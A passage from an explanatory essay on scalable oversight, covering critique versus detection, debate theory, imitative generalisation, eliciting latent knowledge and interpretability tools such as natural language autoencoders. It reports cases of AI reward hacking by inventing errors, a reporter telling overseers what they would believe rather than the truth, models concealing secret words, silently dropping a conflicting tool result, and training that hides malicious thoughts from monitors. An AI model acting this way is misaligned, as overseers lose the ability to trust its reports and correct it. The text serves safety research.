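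Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but for summaries, the gap between the models' critiques and their ability to detect flaws stayed about the same across five models of increasing capability.

Detection can outperform critique even when the missing knowledge could be put into words. This happened in 3-SAT, where every flaw has a one-line description. The model may have detected that an answer was wrong without locating the broken condition. On summaries, Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might recognise the writing style of a labeller whose summaries often have flaws. That would help it choose without identifying the particular flaw. The comparison also slightly favours critique, because a model can offer a criticism it has little confidence in and let the judge reject it. This may help explain the results for addition and RACE.

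It is unclear how much later models have narrowed the gap, because the more recent studies measure different things. On the science questions used by Recchia and colleagues, newer models beat GPT-4o at identifying errors but not at judging whether a solution was flawed, which suggests some progress.

Other results show models failing to mention flaws they can describe. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025), GPT-4o pointed out false premises in 11.0% of cases when not asked to check for them, and DeepSeek-V3 did so in 40.5%. Rates were much higher when the instructions asked for errors. *MMPCBench* (2026) tested five reasoning models on flawed inputs that included images. On average, 46% of the flaws a model identified in its reasoning were missing from its final response. The models were similarly good at identifying flaws while reasoning, but differed widely in how many they reported.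 A reader could find the unreported flaws in the chain of thought, so they are not examples of knowledge that no written step states.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) comes closer to the scan case. The researchers inserted mistakes into models' reasoning and found that the models sometimes reached the correct answer without mentioning a mistake or correction. The models' activations differed in these cases, which suggests that the models had detected the error internally. Nobody reading the text would have known this, although the models might have been able to explain the error if asked.

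Developers can also train models to explain flaws better if they reward the explanation as well as the verdict. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports that a model grading mathematical proofs could earn full reward by predicting the right score while inventing errors. The paper adds a second grader to check that the errors exist and justify the score. The definition of a critique in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) similarly requires a "witness", such as a counterexample or a failing test, that lets someone else evaluate the claim. The model in the scan example cannot provide a witness. If doctors rewarded it for convincing explanations anyway, it could learn to mention irregular edges whenever it suspected cancer.

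### What debaters can learn from verdicts

Debate training also depends on verdicts, and most of the theory about it assumes that the debaters already know how the judge will rule. The theory also tends to attribute an AI system's advantage over people to computing power. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, think the advantage is more likely to come from learning facts that people haven't learned. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It appears to solve problems that are intractable in general, probably because it has learned something about the cases that occur in nature.

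They therefore ask whether debaters can learn the right answers from a judge's verdicts. In each round of their model, a new question arrives with two possible answers. A Proposer picks one and argues for it, a Responder replies, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters never see the correct answer. They know the set of rules the judge might use to decide debates, but not which one the judge uses. A round counts as a mistake if the Proposer picked the wrong answer.

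Lechner and colleagues define the debate learning dimension, d, for two debaters who cooperate to learn the truth. They prove that d equals the smallest limit on mistakes that the debaters can guarantee with a fixed strategy. They calculate d from trees of possible questions, debates and verdicts. Because the debaters never find out which of their past answers were wrong, the calculation must count both past and future mistakes under every judging rule that still fits the verdicts. If d is infinite, no fixed strategy can guarantee a finite limit on mistakes.

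Debaters who oppose each other can do much worse. In one example, the same question comes up every round, and the Proposer has a good argument and a bad one. The judge rules correctly after the good argument, whatever the Responder says, but after the bad one rules for whichever answer the Responder names. The Proposer starts with a random answer and argument and keeps any combination that wins. A Responder trying to limit its worst-case losses has no reason to object, because it loses every round against the good argument anyway, so it may agree with the Proposer. One time in four, the Proposer then starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument, wins every round and never switches.

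Scoring the Responder only on losses it could have avoided gives it a reason to object, and the expected number of mistakes falls to at most 1.5. In another example, opposing debaters can still be wrong in half of all rounds under this scoring, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore cooperative training. But an overseer who could rely on both debaters to pursue the truth would have much less need for debate.

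Wrong verdicts are especially damaging. If the judge errs in k rounds, then in some cases every strategy makes a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. With d = 10, five wrong verdicts could cause on the order of 50 mistakes. In standard online learning, where the learner sees a label after each question, each wrong label adds only about one mistake when there are many of them.

These theorems apply to any sequence of questions, not to questions drawn from a distribution such as natural proteins. AlphaFold motivates the work, but the results don't establish whether debate could supervise a system like it. The theorems also assume that the correct answer to every question has an argument that wins against any reply. X knows of no such argument for the scan, so better training on verdicts would not supply the missing reason.

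### Imitative generalisation

If nobody has written down what a model learned from data, one remedy is to search for a text that could do the same job. Paul Christiano proposed this under the name "learning the prior", and it later became known as imitative generalisation. Barnes explained it to Filan with an example about dog breeds. A set of labelled photos shows every husky on snow, while the new photos, which have no labels, include huskies on grass. The people available to help know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart. A model trained in the ordinary way might learn that snow means "husky" and fail on the new photos. Imitative generalisation works differently:

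1. Propose a guidebook z that describes how to recognise each breed.
2. Ask people how plausible the guidebook is before they see any photos.
3. Have people use it to label the old photos, and compare their labels with the correct ones.
4. Revise the guidebook and repeat, to find the one with the best combined score for plausibility and accuracy.
5. Have people use the winning guidebook to label a sample of the new photos.
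6. Train a model to imitate those labels, and use it on the remaining new photos.

The winning guidebook maximises

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

where P(z) is how plausible people find the guidebook, and P(y | x, z) is the probability that someone using it gives to the correct label y for photo x. "Huskies are large, fluffy and wolf-like" and "huskies are photos with snow" may do equally well on the old photos. The first term then decides, and people find the description of a dog far more plausible.

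Data can still outweigh people's expectations. Suppose people consider one guidebook 1,000 times as plausible as another, and a person using either gives a 90% probability to one of two labels for each photo. Each error that people make with the more plausible guidebook, beyond the number they make with the other, divides the odds in its favor by nine. Four such errors divide the odds by 6,561, which makes the other guidebook more probable.

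For the scans, the search might find an entry such as "small smooth spots beside a thickened blood vessel are often cancerous". A doctor could judge whether that made medical sense and use it on the new scan, so the leaf would have a written reason. The full guidebook might be far too long for anyone to read, but people could use amplification or debate to find and discuss the relevant entries, and models could learn to predict their judgements. A dispute about whether energy or forces works better could end with an entry in the guidebook, without anyone going back through the data.

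The main objection is that the best guidebook may not be readable in any useful sense. One possible entry is "copy the output of this large neural network". It would do very well on the old photos, but the overseer would be back to trusting a black box. People can mark it down as implausible, but that only helps if a readable alternative performs about as well and is feasible to find. Barnes thought that writing out everything AlphaFold knows would be horribly inefficient, and that people wouldn't understand the result.

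Barnes considered a compromise in which the guidebook is a neural network with notes explaining its parts. If a note called a boat detector an ear detector, people relying on it would mislabel dogs. This compromise brings the method close to interpretability research and makes it depend on the same unsolved problems. In 2021, she said she knew of no version that seemed likely to work, though she thought the direction was right.

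### Eliciting latent knowledge

Another approach leaves the knowledge inside the model and trains the model to answer questions about it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to do this when nobody can check the answers. In their example, an AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond. Its predictor takes video from the vault's camera, along with a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system carries out actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

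Some of those actions may be too complicated for people to follow. One plan could let a thief replace the diamond with a convincing fake, and the video would still look good. But to predict the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the swap. The researchers therefore add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple situations where people are confident of the answer, hoping it will also answer honestly in situations they can't judge.

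But at least two kinds of reporter would do equally well in training. A direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the situation into terms people use. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and reports that.

| Situation | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Training: the diamond is safe | Yes | Yes |
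| Training: a thief visibly takes it | No | No |
| In use: a thief leaves a perfect fake | No | Yes |

An honest reporter and a human simulator give the same answers in training, so they score equally and training doesn't favour the honest one. If people sometimes mislabel the training examples, the human simulator even scores better because it reproduces their mistakes. Similarly, if doctors train a reporter only on cases they can confirm, it may learn to give the diagnosis that doctors would give, even when the model has detected something they can't see.

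Christiano and colleagues test possible solutions by looking for a situation in which each would fail. Several attempts improve the training data:

- One person secretly tampers with the vault and labels the result, so a reporter that copies an ordinary observer gets some answers wrong. But a reporter could avoid this by simulating a more careful observer who checks for every trick a person might think of.
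- Assistants trained with amplification or debate help people understand more complicated tampering. But ordinary training may discover things more cheaply than assistants can explain them. Explaining why a protein folds as it does could require a much more expensive model than predicting its shape.
- Imitative generalisation finds people a better way to predict the video. But the best way may not use familiar concepts at all. A person might be able to predict every pixel from it and still not know which part of the description corresponds to the diamond.

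"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" concludes that amplification, debate and imitative generalisation would not solve the problem in the worst case, even if those methods had no other difficulties. Better data alone doesn't seem to be enough, so training also has to favour the direct translator in some other way.

That has proved difficult too. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, or depend more on the predictor's internal state. This should disadvantage a human simulator, which gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same. But a reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose one of the situations a person would consider possible given the video, and then describe that situation. Its answers would vary with the state without reporting what the state represented.

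The main objection to the approach is therefore that no known training method reliably produces the direct translator. It is less clear how often the human simulator would appear in practice. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if it fails in any plausible case, because they want one that keeps working as models become more capable. They also find it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate directly, since the predictor already represents what is happening and simulating a person takes extra computation. An overseer can't tell which reporter training has produced, because both give the same answers to the questions people can check.

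## Reading reasoning from inside the model

An overseer who can't tell a direct translator from a human simulator by asking questions could examine the model's activations instead. The same goes for a distilled X that replies only "1692". The computation behind that reply took place in the activations. Anyone who has the model and the question can rerun it and record every activation, but working out what the activations mean is hard.

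### Probes, interventions and steering

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read one quantity from the activations. To look for 47 × 6 inside X, a researcher would run X on many multiplications, record the activations, and train a probe to predict the first number times the last digit of the second. If the probe also works on new multiplications, the activations contain that product in an easily readable form. X might still not use the product, just as a model can write a line that has no effect on its answer.

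A causal intervention tests whether X uses the information in its activations. Suppose the researcher runs X on 47 × 38 and saves the activations at one place in the network, then runs X on 47 × 36 and replaces the activations there with the saved ones. If that place holds the product of 47 and the last digit, it now holds 376 instead of 282, and X should answer 1786 instead of 1692 if it uses that product. Researchers call this activation patching. It resembles editing a reply in an amplification tree, except that the edit is inside the model.

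Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations. A researcher might subtract the average activations on polite answers from those on rude answers, then add the difference to the model's activations while it writes. If the model becomes ruder, that difference has some influence on rudeness, although the model may normally become rude in another way.

These operations support different conclusions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) separates evidence of association, which a probe provides, from evidence about interventions, which patching provides. A counterfactual claim goes further because it concerns one particular occasion, such as what X would have answered here, instead of 1692, if the stored product had been different. An overseer who asks why X recommended this transit design is also asking about one occasion. Establishing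 a counterfactual claim requires a model of how the network's parts determine one another, and the paper argues that most "counterfactual" claims in interpretability have only interventional evidence behind them.

### Inside a network that multiplies

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined a network trained by stepwise internalisation, a method that gradually removes written working. The task was multiplying two four-digit numbers, the simplest case where this method succeeded and ordinary training failed. The smallest network that could learn the task had two layers and four attention heads (components that fetch information from other positions in the text), and it got all 1,000 test problems right. The same network trained only on questions and answers got about 1% right, and a 12-layer version did no better.

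The researchers began by working out what any successful network would need to know. Each digit of a product depends on the digit products in its column and on the amount carried from the column before. For 47 × 36, the columns are:

| Column | Digit products | Carried in | Total | Digit written | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Tens | 7 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 45 | 4 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
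| Hundreds | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| Thousands | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at 0, the total for column k is

T_k = (sum of aᵢ × bⱼ over all i + j = k) + ⌊T_{k−1} / 10⌋,

where the last term is the carry, rounded down. T_k contains everything the network needs from the earlier columns, so it was a natural quantity to look for.

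In one test, the researchers replaced one digit of a question at random and measured how the network's score for each digit of the answer changed. In the successful network, replacing a digit changed the scores of the answer digits that depend on it, but in the failed network some of these effects were missing for the middle digits of the answer. The researchers then trained probes to read T_k from the second layer, and the probes were much more accurate on the successful network.

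Attention maps, which record the positions each head attends to, suggested how the network assembled the totals. Each first-layer head attended to one pair of digits, one from each number, and stored the result at the position it was processing. When the network wrote a digit of the answer, second-layer heads attended to the earlier positions that held the pairs for that column. For the third digit from the right, two earlier positions held the three pairs needed, and another held pairs from the column before. The stored result is a weighted sum of the vectors for the two digits, which identifies the pair, and later parts of the network can work out the product from it. The researchers therefore inferred the individual products from the pairs, while the probes measured the column totals.

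This differs from the working in the training examples, where 47 × 36 would appear as 282 plus 1410, with one row for each digit of 36. The network may also compute those rows, but the probes did not test for them. A researcher who assumed the network would keep the steps it was shown could have searched for 282 and missed the column totals.

To check their account, Bai and colleagues trained another small network without any written working, but with the additional task of predicting T_k. Its 99% accuracy is good evidence that the column total is what ordinary training misses. It is weaker evidence about the original network, because the new one learned a similar but not identical mechanism. The case that the original network uses its column totals is persuasive but circumstantial, because nobody overwrote a stored pair to see whether the answer changed accordingly. The digit swaps show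 that information travels from the question to the answer, but not that it passes through the quantity the probe reads.

The researchers also had a correct method for the task, so they knew which quantity to look for and its true value in every example. They had trained the network themselves and had a failed one for comparison. Even with these advantages, Bai and colleagues describe the result as a partial reverse-engineering. Nobody has a formula for choosing between transit designs, so a probe would have no known intermediate terms to target.

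### Steps stored as vectors

Some models, called latent reasoning models, reason in separate steps without putting them into words. They feed the activations from the end of one step back in as the next input. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied two such designs, built on models with at most about a billion parameters. Each reasoned in six vectors before answering.

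To read a vector, the researchers listed the ten tokens in the model's vocabulary that it matched best. In one problem, Carmen spends 10 minutes on each crossword and 5 on each sudoku, and completes 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. One vector's list began with 30, a later one had 40 near the top, and the lists ended with 70, the correct total.

When a model answered a school mathematics problem correctly, the researchers found a complete expected solution in its vectors 65% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. They let numbers from the question count as part of the solution. Solutions from other problems turned up only 2% to 8% of the time, so chance does not explain the matches. When a model answered incorrectly, the researchers found a complete expected solution 24% to 36% of the time.

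A second method doesn't require knowing the expected solution. It guesses which calculation could have produced the number in a vector, changes one of the inputs in the question, and checks whether the vector changes as predicted. For the model where this worked best, it found a verified chain for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three such checks, and for 67% when each had to pass all three. It found chains for a much smaller share of incorrect answers. An overseer could treat a missing chain as a warning, but would have less reasoning to read when an answer is wrong and needs diagnosing.

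On logic problems, the models gave almost the same answers when the researchers removed all six vectors, so reading them would have explained very little. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also caution that the vectors may be readable because both designs learned from written solutions. In amplification, X never learns from the working, so there is less reason to expect its intermediate values to resemble words or familiar numbers.

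### A debate inside one model

In *Latent Agents*, Yi, Mueller and Lee (2026) looked inside a model that had internalized a debate among several agents. They first taught a single model the structure of a debate, then trained it to carry out the debate internally, using rewards that changed during training and a limit on output length. Across several models and benchmarks, the trained models matched or exceeded the accuracy of a written debate while using up to 93% fewer tokens.

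The researchers steered the trained models and found directions in activation space that corresponded to individual agents' perspectives. They also used debate to train malicious agents into a model, then steered it away from those agents' directions. This suppressed the harmful behaviour and reduced general performance less than steering a model that had not been trained through debate.

Such directions identify something like the speaker. In the debate about a holiday, an overseer might find one direction for Alice and another for Bob, turn Bob's down, and see the answer change from Bali to Alaska. That would be evidence that Bob's perspective had influenced the answer, but it wouldn't show that Alice had raised the passport or that Bob had replied with the two-week service. A direction for a whole perspective doesn't separate the claims within it. To recover the exchange, researchers would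 have to find each claim in the activations and show which claim answered which.

In the test with malicious agents, Yi and colleagues also knew what to look for because they had put those agents into the model. An overseer would have to find an unplanned agent before steering against it.

### Turning activations into text

A probe can find only what a researcher thinks to look for. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe an activation in words without needing a researcher to ask a specific question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds one from two copies of the model under study, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a short text about it, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that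 text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

If h is the original activation, ĥ the rebuilt one and h̄ the average activation, the measure of success is

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on reconstructing activations, where always guessing the average activation scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The missing 20% to 40% could include details as small as the difference between 272 and 282.

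One case study resembles the problem of an H' that ignores the replies it receives. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's explanations suggested that it had already worked out 491 before the tool replied. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. A feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model read the question, and it contributed more to the answer than the "ends in 92" feature from the tool's reply. The researchers recovered an unwritten result and evidence that the model used it, but not the steps it took to reach 491.

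Editing an explanation can also test whether the model uses what the text describes. When Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers changed the explanation's references from rabbits to mice. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. This worked about half the time, though some of the successful completions were odd.

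The explanations often invented details about the text the model was reading, and this continued throughout training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that did not appear in the passage. Explanations were more reliable on broad themes than on specifics, and claims were more reliable when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. But these error rates cover only claims that someone can check against the text. An overseer needs claims about what the model is thinking, which are much harder to check. A verbaliser that can infer the question and the answer from an activation could make up plausible steps between them.

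Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence that the two copies had developed a private code, like the "states" that pass between MuZero's networks. When they reworded the explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French, reconstruction quality fell only slightly.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether such explanations reveal knowledge that a model doesn't report. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was asked to judge a writer's age group or native language, or when a book was written. Under almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the original text. This is a modest example of recovering knowledge that no written step states. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so on these questions a stronger model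 had less unreported knowledge to recover.

More training did not reliably make the explanations more useful. Scores on every test improved over the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving but some scores fell, including how often an explanation mentioned a plausible method for a mathematics problem. This is probably because training rewards whatever helps to rebuild the activation, and repeating the prompt might do that better than describing the reasoning. The researchers reduced false claims by adding a reward for factual accuracy near the end of training. When they used this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague.

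Another limitation is that explaining every token of a long transcript takes too much compute. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and explaining the average. This made it easier to detect that a model had fabricated something, provided the stretch was no longer than the fabricated passage. But averaging made it harder to find a secret word that the model represented mainly at one position, and it could similarly hide a single wrong step in a long computation.

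### Predicting what would change the answer

An explanation of an answer should help someone predict what would change it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used this standard to test three tools: a natural language autoencoder, an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations) and a sparse autoencoder (which splits an activation into separate features). First, an AI investigator looked for surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find the cause.

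In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). It said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the true range is 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, which indicates that the original names had caused it.

Another AI system then had to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour. It saw the original transcript and, in some versions of the test, could also use one of the tools. None of the tools improved its predictions. This held for two target models and predictors from three companies, and still held after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used each tool.

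The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature that an edit changed and the behaviour in question, but it hardly ever connected them. Among edits that changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. In the rest, the predictor had to guess at a link because the two ideas appeared close together. The output helped the predictor in some cases but misled it by about as much in others.

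Karvonen and colleagues allowed the tools in this test only to read activations, because a predictor that could edit the prompt or the activations could simply run the experiment. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) finds activations more useful when researchers can intervene. Its methods identify the internal representations through which a change to the input affects what a model writes. It also finds that reconstructing activations more accurately doesn't necessarily reproduce the model's behaviour more accurately. Together, the two studies suggest that an overseer should use activation readings to decide which experiment to run, not to explain why the model gave its answer.

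The table compares a written amplification tree with the multiplication study and with the autoencoders on the five conditions for an inspectable step.

| Condition | Written tree | Multiplication study | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Yes, if the developer saves it | Yes, by running the model again | Yes, by running the model again |
| Readable | Yes | Only after a research project | Yes |
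| Checkable | One step at a time, where someone can judge the step | Yes, because the true totals are known | Claims about the prompt are, but claims about the model's thinking mostly aren't |
| Complete | Mostly, though H may know more than the tree contains | Partly | No: 20% to 40% of the variance is missing, and each explanation covers one activation |
| Used | Testable by editing a reply | Likely, but without a direct test | Sometimes testable by editing an explanation |

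Activations have an advantage in the first row, since a model can't answer without producing them. A developer who discarded the tree can't recover it, but can rerun X to get its activations. In the other rows, the written tree is usually as good or better. A transcript contains the actual replies that H' received, while the autoencoder's text, though it looks as readable, is another model's description of the activations.

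### Adding inspection to debate and amplification

Combining internal inspection with oversight dates back to the original 2018 debate proposal, which suggested letting each debater see the other's activations from earlier turns. The two would then become one agent competing against itself, and intentional lies would be trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. Training would treat the shared activations as fixed inputs, so that neither debater would learn to shape its own to manipulate the other.

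This needs no interpretability tool, because Bob learns to use Alice's activations in whatever way helps him win. It could also help with prover-estimator debate, which requires Bob to know what Alice knows. But the judge still sees only the statements, so if Bob discovers that Alice is lying, he has to prove it with an ordinary argument. And if neither debater knows where the flaw in an obfuscated argument is, Bob won't find it in Alice's activations.

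Irving described a stronger version to the Future of Life Institute. In it, Bob tells the judge that Alice made a statement only because she was thinking of some malicious fact. With good enough interpretability, Bob could show the judge that fact in her activations. The debate could then cover a debater's motives as well as the question.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) developed this into debate with transparency tools. Each debater can question an earlier copy of its opponent and inspect that copy's internals, and can win by presenting evidence of deceptive or dangerous thinking. Hubinger's version for amplification is intermittent oversight. Each time there is a change in the model that X is learning to imitate, a human working with copies of an earlier X inspects the current X, using transparency tools and deliberately trying to provoke bad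 behaviour. If they find a problem, the developer can fix it or try another approach.

All of these except the sharing of activations need an accurate tool. If Bob quotes an autoencoder's explanation of Alice's activations, the autoencoder may have invented the passage, and Alice could claim it did even if the passage is accurate. The judge could check by deleting the disputed claim and seeing whether the reconstruction gets worse. In tests on Claude Opus 4.6, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to settle individual cases. The judge would do better to ask for an intervention, such as editing the supposed thought and seeing whether Alice's statement changes.

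The overseer must also be able to use the tool. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that earlier tools, such as sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, "don't speak for themselves". Plain text removes much of that difficulty, but the evidence on whether it improves judgements varies by task. In one benchmark, AI agents were better at finding out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved badly when they had a natural language autoencoder. But the same kind of tool didn't help predict how edits would affect ordinary behaviour. Finding a planted problem may be easier because it tends to leave a distinctive mark.

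Hubinger points out that debaters must learn how to use the tools to inspect each other, what kind of thinking to look for, and that doing so can win debates. Examples of successfully catching deception would require deceptive models, which developers are trying not to create. A debater assigned to the weaker answer also makes arguments it doesn't believe, so the judge has to distinguish these from the deception that matters.

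Pointing at thoughts also makes Alice's reward depend on her activations. If she loses whenever Bob finds a malicious thought, training may remove such thoughts or merely hide them from his tool, much as Google's accidental penalty led a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. Nobody seems to have tested how strongly this would affect activations in a debate. Intermittent oversight is less exposed to this problem because the inspection affects only which models the developer keeps, not X's reward.

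Intermittent oversight also depends on X not becoming stronger than its overseer. Frequent inspections guarantee only that the overseer is at least as strong as the system X was trained to imitate. Hubinger notes that X could become stronger than that system by compressing what it imitates, and that the method has to achieve such compression to be competitive. In the permutation puzzle, an overseer who can follow all 63 look-ups might still not recognise X's shorter procedure in its activations. Even an overseer stronger than X could miss deception if hiding it turns out to be easier than detecting it.

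Comparing each version of X with the previous one might make this more manageable, because the overseer would only need to understand what had changed. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried this on models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and had an autoencoder describe the difference, which revealed the word for most of the models. An autoencoder built for the original model also kept working after light additional training of that model, and its quality dropped noticeably only on the largest of the four models tested. However, a secret word is far simpler than a new way of solving problems, and a full round of distillation could change X much more than light training would.

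Hubinger suggests that an overseer could also check for a simpler property that rules out deception. One candidate is that X chooses its answers by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what the human and the copies of X would say, rather than by their consequences. A model that ignored consequences would have no reason to deceive anyone to bring them about. The overseer wouldn't have to follow X's whole method, but would still need a tool to determine whether X had this property. If the training process doesn't naturally produce models transparent enough for that check, they may never pass it, and a developer who requires it could fall behind competitors who don't.
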